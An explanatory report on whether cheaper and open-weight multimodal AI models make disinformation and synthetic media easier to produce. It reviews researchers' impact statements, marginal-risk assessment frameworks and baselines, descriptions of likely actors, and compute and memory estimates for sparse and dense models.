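# Whether cheaper and open multimodal AI models make disinformation and synthetic media easier to produce

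## What the models do, and why cost and openness matter

Multimodal artificial intelligence (AI) models handle more than one kind of data, most often text and images. They can caption photographs, answer questions about documents, and draw or retouch pictures. They have become cheaper to run, and many are free to download. Some researchers expect these changes to make deceptive material easier to produce. Others reply that people who want to deceive already have the tools they need. The first step in judging this dispute for a particular model is to identify the kinds of data it accepts and produces.

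### Reading pictures and making them

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text, so it cannot produce a picture. *LSVD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing such models, describes the three parts that most of them have. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projection module converts those numbers into a form the language model can use alongside words, and the language model writes the answer piece by piece. People use these models to caption images, answer questions about them, read scanned documents, follow video and search a collection for images that match a description.

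An image generator produces pictures, or edits existing ones, from instructions. Many current generators start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps, guided by the written request. Each step is a pass through the network, so a generator that needs two steps costs far less per picture than one that needs fifty.

The two kinds of model would help a dishonest user in different ways. A generator can produce a photograph of an event that never happened. A vision-language model can't, but it could help someone find a real photograph of a flood and caption it with the wrong country and year. The result would be disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive, even though the photograph is real. Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has generated or altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive. An AI-drawn book cover,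 for example, is synthetic media but usually doesn't deceive anyone. Cheaper vision-language models therefore mainly affect the text that accompanies images, while cheaper generators mainly affect the images themselves.

Some systems, called unified models, now both interpret and generate images. *UniPath* (2026) deals with these models, and its impact statement mentions that progress on them can make synthetic visual content easier to "produce or adapt". Adapting an image takes both abilities, since the system has to work out what is in the image before changing it. The questions about text and pictures both apply to unified models.

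### Who runs the model

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers set during training. Inference is running the trained model to get an output, such as a caption or a picture. The developer pays for training before release, but each output after that adds an inference cost. Most of the argument about cheapness concerns inference because a person who wants ten thousand captions pays for it ten thousand times.

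A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, so the provider can monitor users' requests, refuse some and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and the developer generally cannot see how people use it after they download it. The provider of a hosted model operates its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use, while whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model decides whether to keep them.

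### The worry and the reply

The basic worry is that lower cost and free downloads let more people produce deceptive media, and let each of them produce more of it. *Beyond Trajectory Matching* (2026), which presents a way to make image generators faster, states that more efficient generators "could lower the barrier to producing disinformation or non-consensual imagery". Non-consensual imagery includes sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

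The main counterargument is that a cheaper model does nothing new. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of input, can already write the captions, and hosted products can already make the pictures. Older methods need no AI. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, cites Paris and Donovan's argument that "cheapfakes", manipulations made by ordinary editing, cutting and re-staging, already do significant damage, and that deepfakes, realistic AI-made images or video, amplify it. Their argument therefore only partly supports the counterargument.

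*DRAMA* (2026) describes a method for speeding up multimodal models without retraining them. Its limitations section states that the method is not intended to add any capability that the original model lacked. The next section warns that lower cost may "reduce the barrier for malicious use", including the mass production of misleading answers to questions about images. Both statements can be true, because a lower cost can let more people produce more material even if the model can't do anything new. The disagreement is about whether cost was holding anyone back. If people who want to deceive could already afford as much material as they could use, a lower price changes little. Researchers call the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools allow its marginal risk.

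### Where researchers make the claim

Much of this argument appears at the back of technical papers, partly because of conference rules. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to include a statement of broader impacts in 2020, and its programme chairs replaced the separate statement with a checklist the following year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility, named disinformation among the harms to consider, and promised that reviewers would reward candour about negative impacts rather than punish it. In its 2026 template, NeurIPS keeps the checklist, asks for one or two sentences of justification per answer, and warns that it will reject papers without the checklist before review. Under these rules, authors can include a brief warning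 about misuse with very little effort or risk of penalty.

The warnings are often brief. Wang and colleagues (2026), who shrink vision-language models to make them run faster, mention the risk in half a sentence of their checklist, writing that more efficient models "may also make misuse easier". They do not specify the kind of misuse or who might engage in it. Their experiments measure speed and accuracy on standard question-answering tests, and none concerns deception.

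*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, September 2026) concerns text-only models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and the cost of fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). In an appendix, the researchers warn that lower hardware requirements make it cheaper for malicious actors to build specialised systems for phishing, automated attacks on software, or "the mass production of convincing misinformation". Misinformation is false content, whether or not it is meant to deceive. They also list benefits: universities and start-ups can build capable models without large clusters, small models use less electricity, and a model on a phone or laptop can keep its user's data private.

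The experiments only weakly support the warning about misinformation. Ghosh and colleagues trained models on mathematics, science questions and programming, using a single machine with eight A100 processors, data-centre chips that few individuals own but many can rent. The fine-tuned models beat the originals in 58 of 72 comparisons on mathematics but in only 28 of 72 on multiple-choice reasoning questions. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the training method needs tasks with objective answers that a computer can check. There is no objective answer to check a convincing lie against, so the gains in mathematics are poor evidence that the same training would make better propaganda.

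Papers on image generators tend to name the harm more directly. *IB-Flow* (2026) presents a method that cuts the computation needed for high-quality images by a factor of 25 to 50 and takes only two steps per picture. In its impact statement, the paper says this opens image generation to people with modest hardware, then warns of rapidly made deepfakes, disinformation campaigns and harder real-time detection. *Efficient Image Synthesis with Sphere Latent Encoder* (2026) gives a shorter version of the same warning. But *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026), which also concerns fast image generation, in a single step, answers the question about societal impact with "N/A", on the grounds that the research contributes to "the general development of deep learning".

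The wording of the NeurIPS guidance helps to explain how similar methods come with opposite answers. Under the checklist, authors should point out a harm where there is "a direct path to any negative applications". In the checklist's two examples, researchers who improve the quality of a generative model can legitimately note that someone could use the improvement to make deepfakes for disinformation. But researchers who devise a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not point out that it could let people train deepfake models faster, because the algorithm would speed up almost anything.

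A cheaper vision-language model falls between these cases. Like the generic algorithm, it makes output faster or less expensive but no better, and it does not make deepfakes. But the method applies to a known family of models with known uses, including captioning pictures. The exempted example also concerns faster training, whereas compression makes inference cheaper, and a person producing false captions in bulk would pay for inference repeatedly. The path to harm is shorter than for a generic algorithm but longer than for a better image generator, since somebody still has to supply the false story and an audience.

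Reasonable authors can therefore answer either way. Wang and colleagues mention misuse. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic MoE*, foresee no harm specific to their work beyond the harms of efficient language models in general. They study mixture-of-experts models, which use only a selected part of their parameters for each piece of input. The checklist also includes "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among possible remedies for negative impacts, although efficiency papers warn about the same thing.

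Other guidance sets different standards. In its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS asks researchers to say whether their approach could facilitate harmful deception, impersonate public figures or influence political processes, with no exception for generic methods. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) expects a discussion of societal consequences "while avoiding excessive speculation". An author will therefore tend to include a warning about misuse when following the NeurIPS code, but may leave it out when following TMLR's guidance closely.

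Anyone assessing a model can treat its impact statement as a hypothesis from people who know the method well but have usually not studied propaganda. The statement can show what became cheaper and by how much. The lack of a warning doesn't show that a model is safe. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* has none, although it speeds up image generation much as *IB-Flow* does.

### Lower cost and lost control

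The debate often conflates a model becoming cheaper to use with its developer losing the power to supervise that use. The NeurIPS checklist covers them separately, with one item on societal impacts and the next on safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models and image generators.

Wang and colleagues provide an example of lower cost without greater openness. They worked on five already public vision-language models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. On two consumer graphics cards, their compressed version of one model ran the answer-writing stage on average 4.7 times as fast as a standard method did with the uncompressed model. They released no new model, so they answered "N/A" to the item on safeguards and added that users should follow the original licences. The developers of the five models had already given up control by publishing the weights, and the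 compression method did not reduce their control further. A provider could also use such a method on its own servers to produce each answer at lower cost, and it could still refuse requests and close accounts.

Releasing a model's weights can reduce the developer's control without making the model cheaper to run. Suppose a company has offered a large dense model only through its own servers and then publishes the weights. Each answer takes as much computation as before, and a private user may pay more for it than the company did, because the company spreads its hardware over many customers and keeps it busy. But users who download the model bypass the company's filters and logs, and the company cannot recall the copies.

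Lower cost and greater openness reinforce each other. If only a well-equipped laboratory can run an open-weight model, few people can use it unobserved, whatever the licence allows. If a later method compresses the model enough to run on a home computer, more people can do so, even without a new release. Compression matters less if the model already ran on a home computer, because most of those people could already use it.

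Claims about cost and claims about control also need different evidence. Assessing a claim about cost means finding out how far the price fell and whether price was stopping anyone. Assessing a claim about control means finding out what the provider had been blocking, because a provider that let nearly everything through gives up little protection by publishing the weights. The remedies differ too. *UniPath* recommends misuse monitoring and access controls, which both assume that someone controls the server. *Beyond Trajectory Matching* describes watermarks on a generator's output and records of an image's origin as "fully applicable" to faster generators. That is easy to accept for a hosted generator, since the provider adds the mark, but with an open-weight generator, whether the mark is added depends on the person running the copy.

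## Stating whose ability changes, and compared with what

The claim that a model "lowers the barrier" to disinformation is too vague to test, whether it concerns cost or control. It leaves out who faced the barrier and how high it was before the release. A testable version includes the actor, the output, the scale and the baseline, meaning the existing model, product or tool that an assessor compares the new one with.

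### The parts of a testable claim

The same model can matter a great deal to one actor and not at all to another. A state agency may already employ writers and picture editors, so a cheaper model mostly saves it money. A contractor that sells campaigns might keep the savings as profit or offer more posts for the same fee. A small group of volunteers may have local knowledge but too little time to write, and an individual may have only a laptop.

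The output could be captions, articles, pictures or video, in a particular language and of a particular quality. Scale needs a number, such as captions per month, because "mass production" could mean a hundred or a million. The number should also be absolute, because the same percentage increase can represent very different amounts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a contractor who goes from 100,000 posts a month to 105,000 adds far more material than an individual who doubles their output from ten to twenty.

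Cybersecurity researchers already write claims in this form. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) names the actor, target and method of attack in each scenario, for example a criminal group of a stated capability using ransomware against a small business. It estimates the risk first assuming that AI plays no significant part, then assuming that every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. The difference is the marginal risk. Since real attackers rarely all adopt a tool at once, this result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

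### What changes when the weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known method for estimating marginal risk. Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many tasks. The paper's 25 authors worked mostly at universities and non-profits, but some worked for companies that release or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

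They identify five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones:

- More people have access, because developers struggle to enforce limits on who may download the weights.
- Users can customise the model much more freely, and can even train away its refusals.
- Users can adapt and run the model on their own hardware, without sending data to the developer.
- The developer cannot withdraw the model, because existing copies survive after the official download disappears.
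- The developer cannot, by default, monitor or moderate what people do with it.

Kapoor and colleagues qualify several of these points. People who are free to download a model may still lack the expertise or computing power to use it. Some providers let customers fine-tune closed models, which can also make those models less likely to refuse requests. Companies that host open models for others know which models their customers run, so they could help developers monitor use. Lower running costs widen access and make local use more practical.

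### The six steps

The method is adapted from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. An assessor goes through six steps separately for each kind of misuse.

The first step is to identify the threat by specifying the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and what resources that person has. "A small group puts false captions on old flood photographs before a local election" is specific enough to investigate, whereas "disinformation" is too broad.

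Next, the assessor describes the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse happens without open models. When the question is about a cheaper model, the existing risk should also include what people already do with more expensive ones. Third, the assessor describes existing technical and legal defences. For false captions, these might include fact-checkers and platforms' rules on fake accounts.

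The assessor looks for evidence of marginal risk only after the earlier steps. Sometimes an open model duplicates what people can already get, as when it repeats biological facts from Wikipedia. Sometimes it adds a problem that existing defences already handle. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of phishing emails, which filters can catch whether a person or a model wrote them. The case is serious when the model makes something new possible or produces more than the defences can handle. Besides comparing an open release with the world as it stands, the assessor can compare it with a hosted release of the same model, but must then check how well the hosted safeguards work instead of assuming that closed models are safe.

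The fifth step is to assess how easily people could defend against the added risk, since platforms and governments will respond and open models can also help, for instance by detecting disinformation. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues include forecasts of how far inference costs will fall, because cheaper inference could make misuse easier to scale up. Their method, though written for openness, therefore also suits arguments about cost.

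The marginal risk of open models can differ sharply between kinds of misuse, and a single verdict on whether they are dangerous would hide that. In two preliminary analyses, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for manipulated intimate images.

### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six of them. A study with an incomplete analysis cannot by itself establish that open models increase the risk to society, but they stress that the analysis is not necessarily flawed. Seven hand-picked studies are weak evidence of how common the problem is, and some were not designed to compare open models with anything else.

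The disinformation entry was Musser's 2023 study of how much language models save propagandists. It scored well on threat identification and on stating its assumptions. It covered existing risk only partly, because it gave examples of mass posting by Chinese and Russian state bodies but didn't examine whether the posts influenced many people. Kapoor and colleagues marked existing defences and evidence of marginal risk as absent. The study showed that text had become cheaper to generate, but it didn't show that anyone wanted more text, that the text worked, or that open models could get past existing defences. On ease of defence, it compared the cost of avoiding monitoring on closed and open models but left out what social media platforms could do.

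The efficiency papers that warn of misuse have a similar gap. Kapoor and colleagues also assume, without giving figures, that the cost of distributing propaganda will outweigh the cost of writing it.

They acknowledge three limits of the method. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It covers only known kinds of misuse, so it will miss risks nobody has thought of. And although it can show where developers and platforms need to cooperate, it can't make them do so.

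### When the baseline keeps moving

Assessors can also miss a large total increase in risk if each developer compares its new model only with the previous one. Call the risk before a series of releases R₀ and the risk after the nth release Rₙ. The marginal risk of the nth release is then Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁. Each of these differences can be small while their sum, Rₙ − R₀, is large. For example, if ten successive models each cut the price of a caption by 20 per cent, the tenth writes captions for about 11 per cent of the original price (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

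The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports using marginal risk to keep responses proportionate, but warns of a "boiling frog" scenario in which small increases in risk add up. The objection is stronger for open-weight models because nobody can recall published weights if the total risk turns out to be too high, whereas a provider can withdraw a hosted model. For that reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects basing decisions on a comparison of a developer's new open release with its last one, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

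The number of developers also matters. According to *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ten companies that each raise the risk by 1 per cent in a month together raise it by 10 per cent. The increases only add up this way if each model contributes something different. Ten models that write captions equally well may help a small group hardly more than one would. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can combine models with different strengths, and that some harms grow with the number of users.

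Several companies have nevertheless defended comparing a model with whatever is already available. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks AI developers had published by October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the company might relax its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that the extra risk would be small. OpenAI's policy allowed a similar adjustment if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and the company promised to announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is plausible, since strict safeguards on one model prevent little misuse if an equally capable model without them can be downloaded for free.

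Williams and colleagues reply that a company rarely knows enough about a rival's abilities and safeguards to make the comparison reliably. They also warn that one careless developer could prompt many others to relax at once. OpenAI's August 2025 release of gpt-oss, an open-weight language model, shows how one such comparison can follow another. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls that standard a "moving target", and reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

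One remedy is a fixed reference date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline of older technology, such as the tools of 2023, with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed date for biological and chemical threats, comparing a model's help with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021. But this baseline doesn't cover disinformation. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company handles persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

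Fixing the baseline at a particular date also has a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that a fixed baseline is clear and consistent but could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones proceed. The report also accepts that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep", and it does not choose between the two. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described developers' baselines as inconsistent.

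Much of the disagreement eases when the two baselines are used for different decisions, so an assessor needs both. Comparing a model with the latest alternatives shows what withholding it would achieve. A fixed-date baseline is useful for judging whether ability has grown enough overall to justify action by platforms or governments, even if no single release is to blame.

### Adding the setting in which people use the model

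In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapted marginal risk analysis to the most capable open-weight models. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in how strict the rules are. They still compare a model with existing tools and agree that it adds little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. They consider four things together to decide how much risk is too much.

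Deployment environment is where people run the model and under what oversight. They could run an open-weight model almost anywhere. Threat source is whoever or whatever might set off the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer. Enabling capability is what the model can do to make the harm possible. They judge this by the most a well-resourced actor could get the model to do after altering it, rather than by its behaviour at release. Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm, for example through schools teaching people to check facts.

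The environment, the threat source and the capability together determine how much risk a release creates, while resilience determines how much a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds the resilience. Tse and colleagues want one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each part, so two competent assessors could disagree. They also accept that the same model may be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. This makes the threshold hard to apply to open weights, because people in both societies can download them on the same day.

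An assessor who names an individual as the actor should consider every version of the model that the individual could download, including those modified by others. Someone with no technical training may be unable to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can do it once and publish the result for everyone.

The framework fits cheap models less well. Tse and colleagues base the effort of assessment on how close a model is to the best closed models, and recommend only light measures for releases well below that level. This makes sense for harms that require exceptional ability, but a small model can write a passable false caption, and its low price may matter more than how far it trails the best models. Their answer to the moving baseline is more useful here. They recommend that developers periodically review whether small increases across successive releases together justify changing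 the threshold.

### Describing the actor precisely

Even "small group" can mean different things to different assessors. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers. One policy specified an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others used "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining either term, and some described no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly not published such descriptions. Zhang argues that if two laboratories imagine different attackers, they are measuring changes in ability from different baselines.

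The proposed remedy is to describe an actor by six attributes, each with four or five levels. Zhang designed them for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the last column of the table below gives versions adapted to disinformation.

| Attribute | Lowest and highest levels in Zhang's taxonomy | What a claim about disinformation could specify |
|---|---|---|
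| Technical sophistication | Prompts an existing service; extends what the field thinks possible | Whether the actor can install, run or retrain a model |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; intuitive mastery | Knowledge of the audience's language and politics |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four; an institution of 100 or more | Number of people and how they divide the work |
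| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources; large permanent facilities | Computers, websites and accounts already in hand |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; over $10 million | Budget for the whole campaign |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours; over six months | Time available, including preparation |

Two invented actors might both count as "moderately capable" but want different kinds of help. One is a graduate microbiologist who works alone for months with very little money and would mainly want help with planning. The other is a five-person criminal group with a moderate budget, good technical skills and about a week, which would want missing knowledge about its target. Zhang concludes that evaluators need different tests for each. A disinformation assessor would likewise need to know whether a group lacks writers or lacks fluency in the audience's language, because a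 caption-writing model might help with either.

The boundaries between levels are harder to transfer than the attributes. Zhang derived the spending levels largely from the costs of terrorist and criminal operations, and the time levels from how long terrorists spent planning and hackers stayed undetected in networks. Neither set of figures measures what a propaganda contractor spends or how long a campaign lasts, so an assessor should reset the boundaries using evidence from known influence operations.

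### Two claims about one release

Suppose a company publishes the weights of Heron, an imaginary vision-language model that runs on an ordinary gaming laptop. A badly formed claim would be:

> Heron lowers the barrier to mass disinformation.

The claim that Heron makes disinformation easier to produce doesn't specify an actor, output, scale or baseline, so two critics could reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. One could cite a single false caption written with Heron as proof, and the other could call the claim refuted because state agencies ignored the model.

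A well-formed claim about the same release would be:

> Five volunteers with $500 a month can use Heron to produce 10,000 readable false captions for real photographs each month. The volunteers speak fluent Hungarian and can install software but cannot retrain a model. They could have produced 8,000 with the best model or product available the day before Heron's release, and 500 with the tools available at the end of 2023.

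An assessor can check these figures without writing any disinformation by using all three sets of tools, on the same budget, to produce harmless captions of the same length, and asking Hungarian readers to rate them. If the product available the day before also reaches 10,000, Heron has added nothing for this group. If the original figures hold, Heron has raised the group's capacity by a quarter, and all releases since 2023 have together raised it twentyfold.

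## Working out how much cheaper a model is to run

The number of captions five volunteers can produce on $500 a month depends partly on how much computing each caption takes and how much memory the model needs. Two multiplications give a rough estimate of both. The estimates can be very inaccurate, but they are good enough to tell whether a new model cuts the work by a tenth or by nine-tenths.

### From photograph to caption

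A vision-language model handles its input and output as tokens, which are short pieces of text or small areas of a picture. The vision encoder first cuts a photograph into squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. A photograph 384 pixels wide and high, cut into 16-pixel squares, gives 24 × 24 = 576 squares. Doubling the width and height gives 2,304, so higher-resolution pictures cost much more to process.

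Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a projection module called a PatchMerger, according to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026). The image tokens it produces join the words of the user's request in a single sequence, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), and the language model processes them together.

The processor can read many of a request's tokens at once because the whole request is available at the start. The model has to write the caption one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the processor must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each one. Wang and colleagues point to this repeated fetching as a main reason vision-language models are slow. Prices reflect this difference between reading and writing. The hosting company DeepInfra's price page, *Qwen3.5 35B A3B*, lists a rate about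 seven times as high for a token written as for a token read.

### Two rules of thumb

The usual estimates are:

> operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens
>
> memory ≈ total parameters × bytes per parameter

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. The factor of 2 comes from each active parameter taking part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) gives the same rule for dense and mixture-of-experts models. All of a dense model's parameters are active, whereas a mixture-of-experts model, also called a sparse model, has far fewer active parameters than total ones.

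The rule for operations leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, add a term for it:

> operations per token ≈ 2Nₐ + 4dSL

Here Nₐ is the number of active parameters, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, S is the sequence length in tokens, and L is the number of layers. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a sparse model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops it, gives d as 2,048 and L as 40. For a sequence of 1,200 tokens, the attention term adds about 7 per cent to the first term. For a million tokens, it would be about 55 times as large as the first term if every layer used full attention. Qwen3.5 avoids most of this computation by using a form of attention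 that needs less of it in three layers out of four. The short rule is accurate enough for captioning photographs but can be very inaccurate for long videos.

The memory rule gives a good estimate of file size. A parameter stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so a model with 397 billion parameters should take 794 GB. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, lists that family's model of this size at 807 GB. Running a model takes somewhat more memory than storing it, because the computer must also hold the image, the text so far and intermediate results.

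A model's name can mislead anyone applying the rule. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026, and Qwen's download page lists it at 57 billion parameters. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, explains that about 20.5 billion of them belong to a table of text patterns and a component that guesses several tokens ahead. The program looks up only a few rows of the table at a time, so the table can stay on disk. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running the model locally, shows that the 8-bit version is a 62.3 GB download but needs only 40.5 GB of memory for its parameters. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* reports that putting the table on the graphics card made the model 60 times slower.

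### How a mixture-of-experts model skips work

Much of a language model consists of feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one of these blocks with many alternatives, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-ViE*, set out the calculation, which in simplified notation is:

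> s = Wx
>
> y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

The list of numbers x represents the token. The router multiplies x by its parameters, W, to get a list s with one score for each expert. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores, numbered 1 to k here, and turns their scores into weights g₁ to gₖ that add up to 1. Only those experts run. The layer multiplies each of their outputs by the matching weight and adds the results to get y.

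Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. Softmax, the standard conversion, turns the top two scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so y = 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x). The model doesn't run the other two experts for this token.

The router chooses experts for each token, not for each picture, so an "expert" here is not a specialist in a subject such as medicine. When Zhang and colleagues examined a photograph of a dog, one expert mainly handled the ears, another the eyes and nose, and another the background. Since the next token might go to any of the experts, all of them have to be available.

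MoE-LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL2 brought this design to open vision-language models in 2024. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from February 2026, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus a shared expert that handles every token. It uses less than 4 per cent of the experts but almost 9 per cent of the parameters, because attention and some other parts run every time. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses the same number of experts and has 3.8 billion active parameters. Among larger models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next activates 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters. The Next Web's *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) compares it with Qwen3.7-Plus, which activates 17 billion of 397 billion. By the two rules, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next needs about a third as much computing and memory as Qwen3.7-Plus.

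### Captioning 100,000 photographs

Suppose someone wants captions for 100,000 photographs, and each photograph takes 1,200 tokens: 1,000 for the image and the request, and 200 for the caption. The whole job comes to 120 million tokens, or 1.2 × 10⁸. For a sparse model with 3 billion active parameters, the number of operations is:

> 2 × (3 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁸) = 7.2 × 10¹⁷

A dense model with 35 billion parameters uses all of them:

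> 2 × (35 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁸) = 8.4 × 10¹⁸

The table also includes two smaller dense models, because a dense model of the same total size is not always the most useful comparison.

| Model | Operations for the job | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 35 billion total, 3 billion active | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 70 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Dense, 35 billion | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | 70 GB | 17.5 GB |
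| Dense, 27 billion | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Dense, 4 billion | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ | 8 GB | 2 GB |

The sparse model needs about 91 per cent less computing than the dense model of the same size, but just as much memory. People whose computers have too little memory for the dense model therefore gain little from the sparse one, unless they keep some of the experts in slower memory and accept the delay. Those with enough memory can produce many more captions in the same time. Sparsity mainly increases how much existing users can produce, while smaller models and quantisation do more to increase the number of people who can run a model.

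### What a sparse model gives up

The 91 per cent saving is less useful if the sparse model writes worse captions. Researchers have mainly compared sparse and dense models that have either the same number of total parameters or the same number of active parameters.

Li and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with the same total number of parameters. They trained nearly 200 text-only models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion, varying the share of parameters that was active from 8.7 to 58 per cent. The best share was about 20 per cent at both sizes. Among the smaller models, those with roughly 15 to 48 per cent active predicted text better than a dense model of the same size trained with the same amount of computing. The gain was small, though, and the best sparse model needed 4.6 times as much training text to achieve it. When Li and colleagues gave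 both kinds of model the same text and trained the sparse ones on it several times, the sparse models kept most of their advantage.

Outside that range, the sparse models performed worse than the dense one. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B activates about 8.6 per cent of its parameters, just below the lowest share that Li and colleagues tested. They suspect that a model with less than 10 per cent active has too few working parameters to make good use of what it has learned. Their models were much smaller and could not read images, so the result may not apply to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but it is a reason to doubt that a sparse model with 35 billion parameters is as good as a dense one of that size.

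Alibaba's own figures support this. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.5-35b-a3b* describes the sparse model's overall performance as comparable to Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model from the same family. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen reports 85.3 per cent for the sparse model and 86.1 for the dense one. If the two are about equally good, the 27-billion-parameter dense model is the fairer baseline. Compared with that model, the sparse one does the captioning job with a ninth of the operations, rather than a twelfth, and needs 16 GB more memory at 16 bits.

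Zhang and colleagues instead compared sparse and dense vision encoders with the same number of active parameters. Their smallest sparse encoder correctly classified 72.9 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, against 67.5 per cent for its dense counterpart. At the next size up, the figures were 80.7 and 79.7 per cent. The sparse encoders needed more memory, since each had at least five times as many parameters in total as its dense counterpart.

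*Theia* (Giano, Severini and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant comparison for captions. Two Qwen3.5 models captioned the same 100,000 photographs, mostly of disasters and accidents, to produce training data for smaller models. One was the sparse model with 35 billion parameters, and the other was a dense model with 4 billion. A third Qwen3.5 model then checked, without seeing the photographs, whether the captions mentioned what human labellers had marked, such as a fire or a car accident.

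The two sets of captions were almost equally good. On F1, a score that combines how often the captions are right with how much they leave out, the sparse model got 58.3 per cent and the dense one 57.8. The sparse model did better on some unusual events, by 20.3 points for hailstorms and 7.5 for landslides, and in one example it identified a wrecked aircraft that the dense model described as a boat. Giano and colleagues found mistakes in the human labels, so they treat the scores as a minimum. But both models were scored against the same labels, so these mistakes are unlikely to explain why the scores were so close.

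According to the table above, the small dense model would take a third more operations than the sparse one but only about a ninth of the memory. The sparse model is the worse choice for someone who wants ordinary captions and has little memory. Its advantages are that it needs a little less computing and describes rare scenes better.

Sparsity doesn't seem to make a model's answers more erratic. Grover gave three models arithmetic problems while increasing the randomness of their word choice. Mixtral, a sparse model trained to follow instructions, scored about 30 per cent at every setting, and a similarly trained dense model stayed near 12 per cent. Only the third model, a sparse one without that training, got worse. The models came from different developers and differed in size, so the test can't show which design is more accurate.

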